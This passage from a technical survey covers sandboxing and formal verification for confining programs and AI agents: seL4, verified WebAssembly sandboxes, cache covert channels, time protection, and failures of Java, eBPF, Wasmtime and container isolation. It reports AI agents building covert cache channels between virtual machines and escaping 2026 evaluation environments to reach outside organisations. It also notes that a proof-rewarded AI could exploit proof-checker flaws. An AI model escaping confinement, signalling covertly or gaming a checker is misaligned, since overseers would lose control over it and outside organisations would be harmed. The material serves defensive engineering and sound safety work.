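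All of these proofs cover a kernel running on a single processor core. On Intel and AMD processors, they also exclude hardware support for virtual machines. Many servers that run AI agents use those processors with many cores and virtual machines, so their operators cannot yet have the full set of guarantees.

The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Proofs* claims that nobody has found a functional correctness defect in verified code since 2009. It also reports small defects in every class of unverified code, including the code that starts the machine. The Foundation's *seL4 Version 16.0.0 Release* (2026) gives recent examples. A fault in cache maintenance let a sufficiently privileged program crash the kernel on 32-bit Arm processors, and a second fault let one thread alter a processor register belonging to another thread. Both affected verified configurations, because the proofs assume that cache maintenance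 and switching between threads work. A third fault, in the unverified support for virtual machines on Intel processors, could have given an attacker control of the whole kernel.

The claim of no defects is consistent with these reports because it covers only faults that contradict a theorem. This distinction may not help a user whose verified kernel crashes. But auditors can use the list of assumptions to decide where to look, and for version 17.0.0, later in 2026, the developers audited the code that the proofs do not cover. The seL4 Foundation thanked Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, for reporting several of the issues.

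### Verified sandboxes

A verified kernel separates programs that have their own address spaces. Software fault isolation and WebAssembly separate modules within one address space, so they need different theorems from those proved for a kernel.

Native Client was a Google sandbox that let web pages run machine code. Like the original form of software fault isolation, it relied on a verifier that inspected each module before it ran. In *RockSalt*, Morrisett, Tan and colleagues (2012) built a replacement for that verifier. They proved in the proof assistant Coq that any module it accepts can read and write only its own data, cannot alter its own code, and can leave its region only through the approved entry points. The core of the new verifier is under 80 lines of C and reads tables generated from a formal description of the permitted instructions.

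The proof needed a mathematical model of Intel's 32-bit instructions, which are numerous and irregular. A mistake in the model could have made the theorem worthless, so the researchers compared it with real processors on millions of instructions. The checker was faster than Google's and left the module's code unchanged, so the module ran no slower than it did under Native Client. The theorem does not cover the trusted code behind the entry points, which carries out the module's requests.

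Bosamiya, Lim and Parno (2022), in *Provably-Safe Multilingual Software Sandboxing using WebAssembly*, verified a compiler called vWasm instead of a checker. They proved that the machine code vWasm produces from WebAssembly stays inside the sandbox, but not that it behaves like the original program. A compiled tax program might therefore return the wrong tax, but it could not read its host's memory. Lampson made the same distinction between leaks and wrong answers. Proving only containment made the proof much smaller than a full proof of correctness would have been.

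Long-running programs compiled with vWasm ran faster than they did in interpreters, which carry out WebAssembly instructions one at a time, but slower than with compilers that optimise their output. The same researchers built a second compiler, rWasm, that translates each module into the safe part of the programming language Rust, which the Rust compiler then turns into machine code. The resulting programs ran about as fast as those produced by the leading conventional compilers. However, users of rWasm have to trust the whole Rust compiler, which is far larger than anything in vWasm's trusted computing base.

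Neither compiler's guarantee covers what happens when a module requests a file from its host. Johnson, Laufer and colleagues (2023) verified *WaVe*, a runtime that handles requests for files and network connections. They proved that each request can access only the module's own memory and the files and network addresses that the host has allowed. The proof assumes that operating system calls behave as WaVe's model describes. In the researchers' measurements, WaVe performed about as well as unverified runtimes used in industry.

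The proofs for vWasm, WaVe and seL4 use different tools and different models of the machine, so they do not combine into a single theorem about a module compiled by vWasm and run on WaVe, with WaVe running on seL4. A mismatch between two of the models could leave a gap that would not show up in any of the separate proofs. None of the three sandboxes has a theorem about timing.

### Searching verified software for bugs

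The best comparison between verified and unverified software comes from compilers. CompCert is a C compiler with a Coq proof that the assembly code it produces behaves as the source program does. The compiler is about 6,000 lines long and the proof about 32,000, according to Donaldson (2026), a researcher at Imperial College London who has worked on both proof and testing.

In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (2011), Yang, Chen and colleagues tested CompCert and ten other compilers with Csmith, a tool that writes random C programs. They compiled each program with several compilers and ran the results. If the outputs differed, at least one compiler was wrong. They found more than 325 bugs in total. Every other compiler they tested had errors in its middle stages, which rearrange and simplify the program, but they found none in CompCert's middle stages in six years of processor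 time.

CompCert did have bugs outside the parts its proof covered. Some were in its front end, which reads the C text and was unverified at the time. Another arose because the formal model of the target processor omitted a limit on the size of a number inside an instruction. CompCert sometimes generated instructions that exceeded this limit, but its proof was still valid because the model allowed them. The assembler, the next program in the chain, rejected these instructions, so nobody received an incorrect program.

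*An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) examined IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three systems that spread their work over several computers. It reported 16 bugs, some of which could crash a server or return wrong results. Eleven were in the thin layer of unverified code that connects the proved part to the network, the disk and the operating system. Three were in specifications, and two were in the verification tools, which could report success for a program they had not verified. The researchers found no errors in the coordination protocols, which were the main object of the proofs.

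An April 2026 test examined lean-zip, a version of the widely used zlib compression library. Ten AI agents had written both its code and its proofs in Lean. A central theorem is that compressing any data smaller than one gibibyte and then decompressing it gives back the original. That theorem alone would be a weak specification, since a program that returns its input unchanged would satisfy it, but the proofs also cover the compressed format and its checksums.

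*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes how a tester gave a verified program to a Claude agent for a weekend, after removing the theorems and documentation so that nothing in the code would reveal that it had been proved correct. The agent relied mainly on fuzzing, which means running a program on huge numbers of altered or random inputs to see whether any of them makes it fail. Sixteen fuzzers made 105,823,818 executions in about 19 hours and found no memory errors in the verified code. They did find a buffer overflow, in which a program writes past the end of its assigned memory, in the Lean runtime. The bug was in a routine that allocates memory for arrays, and it was present in every version of Lean up to then. The fuzzers also found that a file could crash the archive parser, which had no theorems, by exhausting the machine's memory.

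This result is encouraging, but it is weaker evidence for proofs than it looks. Lean checks array accesses and manages memory automatically, so even unproved Lean code should rarely contain the errors that the fuzzers were best at finding. The test was also short. If each fuzzer used one core, the test took about 13 days of processor time, less than a hundredth of what Yang and colleagues used on CompCert.

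### Three kinds of failure

These bugs fall into three groups. Some come from a specification that is wrong or omits something that matters, so the code satisfies it and still fails its users. Others are in parts of the program that have no proof. The rest are in the trusted computing base that the theorem depends on, such as the hardware, the language runtime or the proof checker.

| Software | Wrong or missing specification | Unverified part | Trusted computing base |
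|---|---|---|---|
| CompCert | Processor model without a size limit | Front end | None reported |
| Three distributed systems | 3 bugs | 11 bugs | 2 bugs, in verification tools |
| lean-zip | None reported | Archive parser | Lean runtime |
| seL4, version 16.0.0 | None reported | Virtual machines on Intel processors | Cache maintenance, thread switching |

Some cases could go in more than one column. The lean-zip article also describes the parser's crash as a missing specification, since nobody had stated what the parser must do with a misleading file. The fault in seL4's cache maintenance arose because the kernel did not check that memory was still in use before instructing the hardware to act on it. The proof did not require this check because, in its hardware model, such operations were harmless, so the fault could also be called an error in the hardware specification.

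Each group of bugs calls for a different remedy. Engineers can deal with an unverified parser by extending the proof to cover it. More proof will not repair a bad specification, because a program can be proved to meet it, as PocketFlow's vacuous condition showed. People have to find those errors by reading the specification, testing it, or proving that it implies something they understand better, as the seL4 team did with integrity. Engineers can make the trusted computing base smaller or check it by independent means, such as the seL4 tool that checks the compiler's output.

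These counts are not reliable estimates of bug rates, because three systems are a small sample and researchers who know that a program is verified will concentrate on the parts without proofs. Attackers will also concentrate on those parts. A single fault in the runtime may let a confined program escape, even if all the code above the runtime is correct. A fault that only crashes the program is less serious, since a confined program is allowed to fail.

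### When an AI writes the proof

Until recently, the main reason for leaving code unverified was the effort that proofs required. Donaldson had moved from proofs to fuzzing because proofs did not scale, and now thinks that AI may change this. He reports that the models of late 2025 were markedly better and helped him complete a sizeable proof in Lean, which he had not used before. He also expects AI to repair proofs when the code changes, which would reduce the work that the seL4 team faced. This is one expert's experience rather than a measurement, but the completion of lean-zip by ten agents also suggests that AI is making proofs more practical.

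Proofs that take less work to produce should therefore reduce the second group of failures. A team that once had the resources to verify only a compression algorithm may now be able to verify the parser too. Donaldson and his colleagues have started a project called Keystone to verify the software that serves language models to customers. One of their concerns is that isolation could fail between customers whose requests share a GPU. Donaldson is less hopeful about fully automatic verification, because it has to search an enormous number of possible states and a clever model cannot reduce that number.

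AI has also made the remaining bugs easier to find. One person ran the lean-zip test with one agent over a weekend. Developers can use such agents to audit their own code, but so can attackers looking for flaws, so leaving a small part unverified is riskier than it was when finding a flaw took an expert months.

Specifications benefit much less. Donaldson warns that people must take special care before letting an AI write both the statement and the proof. He recommends reviewing specifications carefully and testing them, including by fuzzing. This takes human attention, and a model that produces ten times as many proofs also produces more specifications for people to read.

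Mathematicians and engineers use a proof assistant to find out whether their theorem is true, so they have no reason to exploit a flaw in its proof checker. An AI rewarded for every accepted proof does have a reason, even if it has no wish to escape. One flaw can be enough, because anyone who can prove a single false statement can use it to prove any other, including "this program is confined". At one recent count, the public bug tracker for Agda, another proof assistant, had 9 open and 74 closed reports labelled "false", meaning that they describe ways to prove a falsehood.

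Most of the risk lies outside the small kernel that makes the final check. A Lean file can run code while Lean processes it, and it can change the notation so that a theorem doesn't mean what it appears to mean. ACL2, a proof assistant based on Lisp, lets a file mark certain code as trusted without proof. These features help honest users, but a supervisor checking files from an untrusted AI needs a stricter procedure, such as SafeVerify's.

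Lean's developers offer another tool for this purpose, called comparator. It processes the untrusted file inside a sandbox built on Landlock, exports the finished proof as plain data, and gives that data to a proof-checking kernel outside the sandbox. To get an invalid proof accepted, an attacker would have to exploit a flaw in the proof-checking kernel or break out of the sandbox while Lean was processing the file. Independent proof-checking kernels can cross-check the proof, but the sandbox depends on the Linux kernel, which nobody has verified.

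## Measured leaks through shared hardware

The confidentiality proof for seL4 assumes that its hardware model includes every channel, but the best-known channels missing from the model are inside the processor. Main memory is slow, so a processor keeps copies of recently used data and instructions in caches, which are small, fast memories on the chip. It also records which way a program's recent branches went to predict the next ones, and it fetches data early if it expects a program to need it. The instruction set, the published description of what each instruction does, mostly omits these mechanisms, which change a program's speed but not its results.

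This hidden state depends on what ran recently. If two programs take turns on one core (a processing unit of the chip), the first can affect how fast the second runs, even if the supervisor gives them no shared files or memory. Programs on different cores usually share the largest cache and the connection to main memory, so they can slow each other down while both run. A proof about addresses, files and messages does not cover these effects, as *Can We Prove Time Protection?* (2019) acknowledges for seL4.

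These channels are modern forms of Lampson's leak 6, in which the service signals by varying the load on the machine. They are much faster than the channels of the 1970s because a cache responds in billionths of a second, while disks then took hundredths.

### A fast channel between two cloud machines

Cloud providers often run virtual machines for several customers on one computer. In *Hello from the Other Side*, Maurice, Weber and colleagues (2017) built a covert channel through the processor cache between ordinary programs in two virtual machines on the same computer. The channel sustained more than 45 kilobytes per second on Amazon's EC2 service, according to The Register's *Researchers steal data from shared cache of two cloud VMs* (2017), and was reliable enough to carry an encrypted remote login. At that rate, sending a 256-bit key takes less than a thousandth of a second, and sending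 a gigabyte of records takes about six hours.

Schwarz and Weber (2017), two members of the team, explain in a companion paper that error detection and correction gave error-free transmission even though other programs on a cloud server constantly disturb the cache. This agrees with the capacity formula, under which noise slows a channel but closes it only if the receiver can do no better than guess. Many people had assumed that such noise would make the channel useless, and most of the proposed countermeasures added more noise.

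The experiment needed two virtual machines on the same computer. The Register cites a 2015 study that found it possible to arrange this at Amazon, Google and Microsoft. The experiment also needed cooperating programs at both ends, so the rate measures how fast a dishonest service could send out data it already holds, which is Lampson's problem, rather than how fast an outsider could steal data from an honest customer.

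The Tom's Hardware article *OpenAI's isolated red-team AI agents built a hidden CPU cache channel* describes tests, published by OpenAI in October 2026, in which AI agents in separate virtual machines communicated through shared hardware when asked to. Most of the channels were slow, and OpenAI had usually pointed the agents to the channel or given them a protocol. OpenAI responded by adding monitoring checks that look for models trying to collaborate, according to Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*. These checks may detect a model that is sending data, but they don't close the channel it uses.

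### What Spectre did to isolation by language

In January 2018 researchers announced Spectre, a class of attacks that can make innocent code act as the sender. *Spectre Attacks* (2018) explains that fast processors save time by guessing which path a program will take and running ahead along it. If the guess is wrong, the processor restores its registers to an earlier checkpoint and discards the work. But the discarded work leaves traces in the caches, and the traces can depend on data that the program was not allowed to read. Designers had assumed that wrong guesses did not matter for security because the program's results are correct whether or not the guess is right.

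Speculative execution undermined the language-based methods described earlier. WebAssembly runtimes and the eBPF verifier, for example, rely on a program never continuing past a check that it fails. When the processor wrongly guesses that a check will pass, it may briefly run the code that follows. The theorems about these languages are still true of the program's official results, but they no longer imply that the program cannot learn its host's secrets. Protection against unauthorised changes is less affected, because the processor discards anything written after a wrong guess.

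In *Spectre is here to stay* (2019), McIlroy and colleagues, who worked on the JavaScript engine of Google's Chrome browser, concluded that on the processors of the time no programming language could keep data secret from untrusted code in the same address space, and that no known software remedy was complete. Browsers therefore turned to separating websites by process. Chrome began to give each website its own process by default on desktop computers in 2018, and Firefox followed in 2021. This brought back the overhead of crossing between processes, which Wahbe and colleagues had avoided by putting untrusted modules in their host's address space.

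Running each website in a separate process keeps other websites' secrets out of the memory that a processor's wrong guess can reach. The processes still share caches, so this does not confine a malicious page, which can use the caches to signal a secret it has received to another process.

### Time protection

In *Time Protection*, Ge, Chothia and colleagues (2018) argued that an operating system should prevent timing leaks as a basic duty, just as it protects memory. They built the necessary mechanisms into an experimental version of seL4. The supervisor sorts programs into domains that must not leak to one another, and flushes or partitions all hardware state that the domains would otherwise share.

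The supervisor flushes, or clears, the small first-level caches, the stored address translations and the branch predictors before another domain gets the core. Flushing small structures takes little time, but it cannot prevent leaks between two domains that use the same cache at the same time.

For the larger caches, the supervisor uses page colouring. The address of data in memory determines which part of a cache can hold it. Pages that map to the same part have the same colour, and the supervisor gives different domains pages of different colours. If a page is P bytes long, a cache of S bytes that can hold w items in each position has S/(wP) colours. The Intel processor in the tests has 4-kibibyte pages and a 256-kibibyte second-level cache with w = 8, which gives 256/(8 × 4) = 8 colours, or four for each of two domains. Its 32-kibibyte first-level data cache has only one colour, so the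 supervisor has to flush it.

System calls leave traces in the caches too, so each domain gets its own copy of the kernel in memory of its own colours. The kernel also blocks interrupts from devices that belong to other domains. Flushing takes longer when a domain has changed more data, so a domain could send a message by varying the length of a switch. To prevent this, the kernel waits until a fixed time has passed since the switch began, about 59 microseconds on the Intel processor and 63 on an Arm processor.

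### What still leaked, and what it cost

Ge and colleagues ran cooperating senders and receivers on both processors and estimated how much the receiver learned from each signal. The table lists some of their estimates in millibits (thousandths of a bit). The last column gives the largest estimate that sampling error could plausibly produce if nothing leaked.

| Channel | Without the defence | With time protection | Sampling error alone |
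|---|---|---|---|
| Intel, first-level data cache | 4,000 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Intel, second-level cache | 2,700 | 50.5 | 3.7 |
| Intel, traces of system calls | 790 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| Arm, first-level data cache | 2,000 | 30.2 | 39.7 |
| Arm, second-level cache | 1,900 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| Arm, length of the switch | 1,400 | 210 | 237 |

Most of the protected channels are indistinguishable from no leak, but the precision of the measurements varies. In the last row, a remaining leak of a fifth of a bit per signal could have gone unnoticed. The second-level cache on the Intel processor certainly still leaked. Ge and colleagues attributed this leak to the mechanism that fetches data early, because the estimated leak fell to 6.4 millibits when they switched it off.

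They classed any leak below one millibit as closed or negligible, including the remaining leak from system calls, but that leak is larger than sampling error explains. In that test, the two programs already had separate colours and shared only the kernel. Each signal took two milliseconds, so the unprotected channel carried 395 bits per second and could send a 256-bit key in under a second. At 0.6 millibits per signal, the channel would carry 0.3 bits per second and take about 14 minutes to send the key. The defence reduced the leak by a factor of about 1,300, which is enough to protect a database but may not be enough to protect a key.

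In another test, the sender leaked information unintentionally. It repeatedly decrypted a file with the encryption software GnuPG, and a program on another core could read the secret key from the sender's pattern of cache use. Once the two programs had different colours, the second program detected no activity.

The defence slowed programs down very little. On the Intel processor, a switch between domains took about 30 microseconds before padding, compared with less than one in unmodified seL4 and 271 when the kernel cleared every cache. With a switch every 10 milliseconds, padding to the fixed time added about 0.7 per cent overhead. Having a smaller share of the cache slowed most benchmark programs by less than 2 per cent. In tests with a hostile neighbour, the worst slowdown was 5.5 per cent, and one program on the Arm processor ran 2 per cent faster because the neighbour could no longer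 push that program's data out of the cache.

These benchmarks ran calculations that did not exchange messages with another domain. seL4 normally delivers a message in about 380 processor cycles, or a tenth of a microsecond on the Intel machine. Under full time protection, a message to another domain may have to wait up to 10 milliseconds for the next switch. Two AI agents in separate domains that exchange messages constantly would therefore lose far more than a few per cent of their performance.

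### Attempts to prove that nothing leaks

Measurements can reveal a leak, but they cannot show that none exists. Proving the absence of leaks directly would require knowing exactly how the processor orders its memory accesses and what its caches discard. Manufacturers leave these details unspecified so that they can change them.

Buckley, Sison and colleagues (2023), in *Proving the Absence of Microarchitectural Timing Channels*, found a way around this. They track a set of "touched addresses", which contains every memory location that the kernel might use on behalf of the current domain. The set is a deliberate overestimate. The proof then covers every possible sequence of accesses within the set, so it does not need to know which one occurs. It goes through in these steps:

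1. If the set stays within the current domain's partition, no sequence of accesses can affect another domain's part of the larger caches.
2. Traces in the core itself may contain secrets, but the flush removes them before the next domain runs.
3. The time that the flush takes may also depend on secrets, but the padding hides it.

The proof assistant Isabelle checked the resulting theorem, which applies to any kernel that meets the stated conditions and runs on suitable hardware. Buckley and colleagues had not yet proved that seL4 meets those conditions. Many of seL4's existing proofs depend on memory reads changing nothing, but every read may now add to the set of touched addresses. As of 2023, the researchers had made no significant progress on repairing the refinement proofs, which connect the specification to the C code.

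Buckley and colleagues have already found a weakness in the design of Ge and colleagues' kernel. At each switch, that kernel loaded the few pieces of data that all domains share into the cache, to put that part of the cache into a known state. Ordinary reads cannot guarantee this without a precise description of how the cache chooses what to discard. Buckley and colleagues now think that seL4 can reduce the shared data to the schedule, which the kernel reads in the same order at every switch. They also measured the system-call channel on their own version of the kernel. The channel leaked 9.6 millibits with a shared kernel and 0.1 millibits, no more than sampling error, with separate ones.

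The proof about seL4 is unfinished. In *Refining seL4's Accounting of Touched Addresses for Time Protection*, Liang (2025) demonstrated a method on a small part of the kernel and argued that it would scale to the rest. In *Where are we with time protection?* (September 2026), Robert Sison, who co-led the 2023 work, reported that a new approach had removed the main cause of damage to the existing proofs. He said the verification was ongoing.

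The 2023 theorem also covers only a single core and domains that have no permitted way to communicate. If a policy lets domain A notify domain B but allows nothing to flow back, sending a notification still leaks information about B to A, because the time the kernel takes to deliver it depends on the state of B's part of the cache. Sison's talk also covered new ways for domains to communicate under time protection, which the group has implemented on a RISC-V system.

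### The missing hardware support

All of this depends on the processor. In an earlier paper, Sison (2026) writes that the proof effort relies "entirely on a new hardware–software contract", a promise from the manufacturer about what software can clear or divide. The Intel and Arm processors that Ge and colleagues tested contained state that no instruction could reset. The Intel processor also had no usable instruction for clearing only the first-level caches, so the kernel had to replace their contents with its own. This relied on undocumented behaviour and took about 25 microseconds. Ge and colleagues estimated that a dedicated instruction would take less than one.

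An instruction called fence.t, designed for the open RISC-V instruction set, clears all the hidden state in a core and then waits until a fixed time. Buckley and colleagues report that on a simple core it closed every known channel of this kind, added 0.4 per cent to the silicon and took no longer than clearing the data cache alone. Faster processors, which execute instructions out of order, have much more hidden state. Wistoff, Heiser and Benini (2024) adapted the instruction for one such core in *fence.t.s*, reducing performance by 1.0 per cent. Chip area and speed are therefore weak reasons for manufacturers to leave the feature out, although both cores were open designs, simpler than those in large servers.

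Memory bandwidth is harder to protect because two programs on different cores can signal by using more or less of the connection to main memory, and neither flushing nor colouring prevents this. Intel offers a way to limit each core's share, but Ge and colleagues consider it too approximate to stop a covert channel. They therefore require that only one domain run at a time, on however many cores it uses. Cloud providers would not accept this restriction, because they make money by keeping every core busy. For clouds, Ge and colleagues aim to stop only side channels, reasoning that a dishonest virtual machine can send data over the network anyway.

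A customer who cannot wait for better processors can rent a whole computer. Cloud providers sell this as a dedicated instance, and The Register described the 2017 experiment as a reason many customers pay for one. A dedicated instance removes every channel through the processor between that customer and others, including channels nobody has discovered. But a customer whose job needs a tenth of the machine still pays for all of it, and the customer's own programs still share the processor. If a law firm runs one AI agent per client on a dedicated server, information could still leak between the agents through the processor unless each agent has a separate machine.

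### Masking and enforcement on a real processor

Lampson's masking rule would let the customer decide what a service puts into each channel. For a cache, the customer would have to specify which parts the service fills and when, and nobody could do that for a realistic program. Time protection makes such a specification unnecessary because the next domain always starts with the core in the same cleared state, whatever the service did to it.

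Enforcement is also easier than Lampson feared. He expected the supervisor to hold the whole program to a fixed pattern of use, whereas seL4 only has to make its own switch between programs take a fixed time. This lighter requirement covers what other programs on the machine can measure, but it does not hide how long the service's own calculation takes. Buckley and colleagues treat such delays as the program's responsibility, which is reasonable for honest programs but not for a confined one. If an outsider can see when the tax figure arrives, the supervisor still has to pad the service's running time.

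Lipner's alternative was to take away the receiver's clock. Ge and colleagues think this is feasible only in extremely constrained settings. IMP is one such setting, since its programs cannot read the time. Ge and colleagues also mention StopWatch, which does something similar for ordinary software by running three copies of it and releasing each event at the median of their times. This works but greatly reduces performance.

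Where a channel stays open, the supervisor can still bound it, as Lampson suggested. One way is to switch domains less often, but this helps little. If the unprotected system-call channel carried the same 0.79 bits per signal but only one signal per second, it would leak a 256-bit key in about five and a half minutes, and programs would have to wait up to half a second for each turn. Time protection with 10-millisecond turns slows the leak much more. At 0.6 millibits every 20 milliseconds, the channel carries 0.03 bits per second and would take about two and a half hours to leak the key. A service that runs for ten minutes could then send about 18 bits, so little of each key would leak if the customer changed it after every job.

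## The record of deployed sandboxes

Laboratory measurements show what researchers can extract from a machine under conditions they choose. Years of ordinary use expose a sandbox to hostile programs, hurried administrators and changes in the software around it, and so provide different evidence. A deployed sandbox can fail because its design does not suit the job, because the checker that admits programs makes a mistake, or because a layer below it, such as the kernel or the processor, does not behave as its design requires. It can also be misconfigured, so that a working mechanism is turned off or allows more than anyone intended.

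### Java's Security Manager

Java had a sandbox from its first release in 1996. Web browsers downloaded small Java programs called applets, and Java's Security Manager blocked their access to the user's files and the network. Only code already on the computer was trusted. OpenJDK's *JEP 411* (2021), a proposal from the project that develops Java, explains that Java's first standard library had only eight packages, so its developers could require a Security Manager check before every risky operation.

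The library grew quickly. In Java 1.2 the developers redesigned the Security Manager to treat all code as untrusted and give each piece only the permissions it needed. The principle is good, but applying it inside a large library took a great deal of work. *JEP 486* (Mullan and Buckley, 2024) counts over 1,000 methods that had to check for permission and over 1,200 that had to use stronger permissions than their callers had. For example, when a program asks for the local time, the library reads a time-zone file that the program may have no right to read. The library's developers had to review every change to these methods.

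Using the Security Manager was hard too. A policy could grant permissions but not take them away, so a company that wanted to let a program read files from only one folder also had to find and list everything else the program legitimately did. The Security Manager checked all the code that had led up to a request, so an application usually needed every permission that its libraries used. The easiest solution was to grant every permission. The checks also slowed programs down, so Java left the Security Manager off by default for programs started from the command line.

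According to Mullan and Buckley, very few applications enabled Java's Security Manager, and most of those gave their code every permission. They were maintainers who wanted to drop the feature, and they relied on experience rather than a count of users. Java 17, released in 2021, began printing a warning whenever a program enabled the Security Manager. Mullan and Buckley saw hardly any discussion of these warnings among Java developers, which supports their claim. But this is weak evidence about organisations that stayed on older releases, since they never saw the warnings.

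The threat had also changed. In 2018, Oracle's version of Java dropped the browser plug-in that ran applets. OpenJDK judged that the Security Manager could not address 19 of the 25 entries on a 2020 industry list of the most dangerous software weaknesses, or stop attacks like Spectre. Java 24 permanently disabled the Security Manager in March 2025. Java now reports an error and exits if someone tries to enable it at startup, which is safer than running the program without the protection its owner expected.

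The Security Manager had some ordinary security holes, and the developers wrote tests to keep known applet escapes closed. But most machines did not run it. The main failure was in the design, which spread the boundary over a thousand places in a growing library and was so hard to configure that few people tried. OpenJDK now advises people to confine the whole Java process from outside, with containers, hypervisors or operating-system filters.

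### The eBPF verifier

The developers of eBPF originally meant it to be safe for all Linux users, including those with no special rights. Its safety depends on the verifier, which has had bugs.

*eBPF Security in the Wild* (Chen, Ming and colleagues, 2026) describes a flaw in the eBPF verifier that became public in 2022. The verifier is supposed to forbid arithmetic on a pointer that may be null until the program has checked it. It enforced this with a list of pointer types. When the kernel developers introduced a new type in Linux 5.8, they did not add it to the list, so the verifier could accept a program whose real values differed from those the verifier had calculated. *Unleashing Unprivileged eBPF Potential with Dynamic Sandboxing* (2023) describes the whole verifier as essentially a blocklist. The verifier therefore has the same weakness as Lampson's list of channels, since it lets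 through anything that people forget to list.

How often the verifier is at fault depends on which records one counts. *Unleashing Unprivileged eBPF Potential with Dynamic Sandboxing* found 56 eBPF flaws from 2010 to 2023 in the public catalogue of security flaws, and most were in the verifier. Chen and colleagues also searched the history of fixes to the kernel's source code and the reports of an automated testing service. They found 2,766 flaws from 2016 to 2025:

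| Part of eBPF | Flaws | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Runtime, which carries out approved programs and their requests | 1,851 | 67% |
| Verifier | 520 | 19% |
| Compiler that turns approved programs into machine code | 222 | 8% |
| Accompanying tools outside the kernel | 172 | 6% |

The four counts in the paper add up to one less than its total. Only 197 of the flaws came from the public catalogue, and 88 per cent came from fixes in the source code.

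The two counts measure different things. A search through fixes picks up many faults that no attacker could use, such as memory that the kernel fails to release. A verifier error is probably more likely to receive a catalogue entry because it can admit a hostile program. The shorter list may therefore be the better guide for someone who wants to confine hostile code, but the longer one shows that a perfect verifier would have left most of the faults in place. Of the 642 cases that Chen and colleagues studied closely, the largest group was 135 mistakes in coordinating simultaneous activities, and another 100 faults were in other parts of the kernel that eBPF programs could reach.

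Several Linux distributions stopped relying on the verifier against hostile users. Debian (2021) barred unprivileged users from loading eBPF programs by default that August, and Ubuntu did the same in its 21.10 release. A new attack related to Spectre prompted Ubuntu to extend the change to its older releases on 8 March 2022, because the only known method required the attacker to load eBPF code. The attack exploited a flaw in the processor, so a correct verifier would not necessarily have stopped it. Ubuntu also cited eBPF's history of security flaws. Red Hat Enterprise Linux also requires a privileged user to load eBPF programs, according to Red Hat's *CVE-2021-29154*.

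This decision proved its value in August 2025, after a researcher had reported 11 more eBPF flaws at once. In *Linux kernel: eBPF vulnerabilities*, a message to a public mailing list, the security specialist known as Solar Designer (2025) wrote that, according to the distributions' private discussion, the default setting fully removed the exposure. He had asked whether any distribution still allowed unprivileged use by default, and "no one spoke up". He therefore thought that reviewing and fixing each flaw individually was less important.

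Another contributor asked whether attackers could reach the flaws through classic BPF, an older and simpler format. Ordinary programs use classic BPF to set up seccomp filters, which Sandlock and many other sandboxes rely on. Administrators can hardly bar it without taking away one of the main tools that programs use to confine themselves.

By default, the distributions no longer rely on the verifier to confine untrusted users' programs, which makes them safer but gives up the original purpose. The verifier still catches administrators' mistakes. *The eBPF Runtime in the Linux Kernel* (2024) concludes that eBPF remains largely useful only when the kernel can trust the user. It also suggests that better guarantees about the verifier and the compiler might one day allow developers to relax the restrictions.

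### WebAssembly engines

A WebAssembly engine translates each module into machine code, which can access any address in the process, so a compiler bug can break the language's guarantees.

Wasmtime, a widely used engine for running WebAssembly outside browsers, has had serious compiler errors. In March 2023 its developers announced that the compiler calculated some addresses wrongly on Intel and AMD processors, which could let a module read and write its host's memory. In April 2026 they announced that, under certain settings on Arm processors, the machine code could check one address and then use another.

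Other faults come from the runtime around the compiler. A November 2025 advisory described a fault in Wasmtime's interface for host programs written in Rust, which could treat memory shared between threads as if no other thread could change it. The developers rated the risk as low, and the fault affected only hosts that used shared memory in this way.

In all three cases the language's design was sound, and the check that a module must pass before it starts worked correctly. The faults were in the trusted computing base below that check. The proof for vWasm covers compiler errors like those of 2023 and April 2026, but it would not cover a mistake in the host's interface. Wasmtime's developers released corrected versions in response to each announcement, but a host is protected only after installing one.

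### Copy Fail and the shared kernel

Containers were among the alternatives that OpenJDK recommended to Java users. Because containers share a kernel, they confine programs only as well as that kernel enforces its rules. A flaw called Copy Fail, disclosed on 29 April 2026, let a program with read-only access to a file change what other programs read from it, violating one of the most basic of these rules.

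CERT/CC's *Linux kernel contains local privilege escalation vulnerability (Copy Fail)* (2026), a note from a US centre that coordinates responses to software flaws, describes a flaw in the kernel's cryptographic code through which a user without special rights could take full control of a machine and a program might also escape from its container. The University of Toronto's *"Copy Fail" Linux kernel LPE and container escape* (2026) traces the flaw to kernel version 4.14 and CERT/CC traces it to 4.17, but both date it to 2017.

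Nobody had reported Copy Fail in more than eight years, although Linux is one of the most closely inspected programs in the world. Taeyang Lee of the security company Theori found it with help from an AI-based tool for analysing code. Moon and Varshney cite the flaw as a consequence of relying on sandboxes that people have audited but not formally verified. Flaws that last for years are common in the kernel. *SafeBPF* (2024) cites research in which they remained for an average of 1,800 days, or almost five years.

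The fix took less time to write than to distribute. According to UCLA's *Linux Kernel Local Privilege Escalation Vulnerability (Copy Fail)*, the Linux security team received the report on 23 March, and the developers added a fix to the main kernel on 1 April. Most users get their kernel from a distribution, which has to prepare its own update. A working exploit was public within a day of the disclosure, and Microsoft's *CVE-2026-31431* (2026) warned on 1 May that the flaw affected cloud systems widely. SUSE had released updates by 7 May. On 8 May, more than five weeks after the fix, CERT/CC was still advising users to install their distribution's update once it became available.

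The layer below the container had failed, so an operator could have given a container the right files and network access and still have been exposed. Configuration could still limit the damage. For operators who could not update at once, CERT/CC recommended disabling the affected feature or using seccomp to stop containers from requesting it. It also suggested blocking the feature with an eBPF program, which an administrator can still load. An operator who had already blocked every kernel feature that the containers did not need might have been protected before anyone knew about the flaw.

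Virtual machines held up better against Copy Fail. Each has its own kernel, and the flaw could give an attacker control of that kernel, but it offered no direct way to reach the host or neighbouring virtual machines. This one case supports Lampson's ranking of virtual machines above operating systems, though it does not show that virtual machines are free of flaws.

### AI test environments in 2026

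In August 2026, OpenAI reported that agents in a cybersecurity evaluation had escaped their isolated environment in July and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic reported in July that its models had reached the systems of three organisations during evaluations, because the test environments still had internet access.

OpenAI's agents defeated a barrier, whereas in Anthropic's evaluations there was no barrier where the models got out. Engineers can repair a flawed barrier once they find the flaw, but they also have to ask whether the same kind of barrier will hold the next, more capable model. An open route to the internet is a configuration error, and it is not evidence of how strong the sandbox would have been if set up correctly. Even a verified kernel would not have helped, since the seL4 proofs apply only if the system's owner has configured it to match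 the intended policy.

A missing barrier is much easier to detect in advance. Before each evaluation, an automated test inside the environment can try to reach several outside addresses and block the evaluation if any attempt succeeds. The test takes seconds and requires no knowledge of the model. It cannot find a flaw that only a determined attacker would discover, so it does little to prevent an escape like the one from OpenAI's environment.

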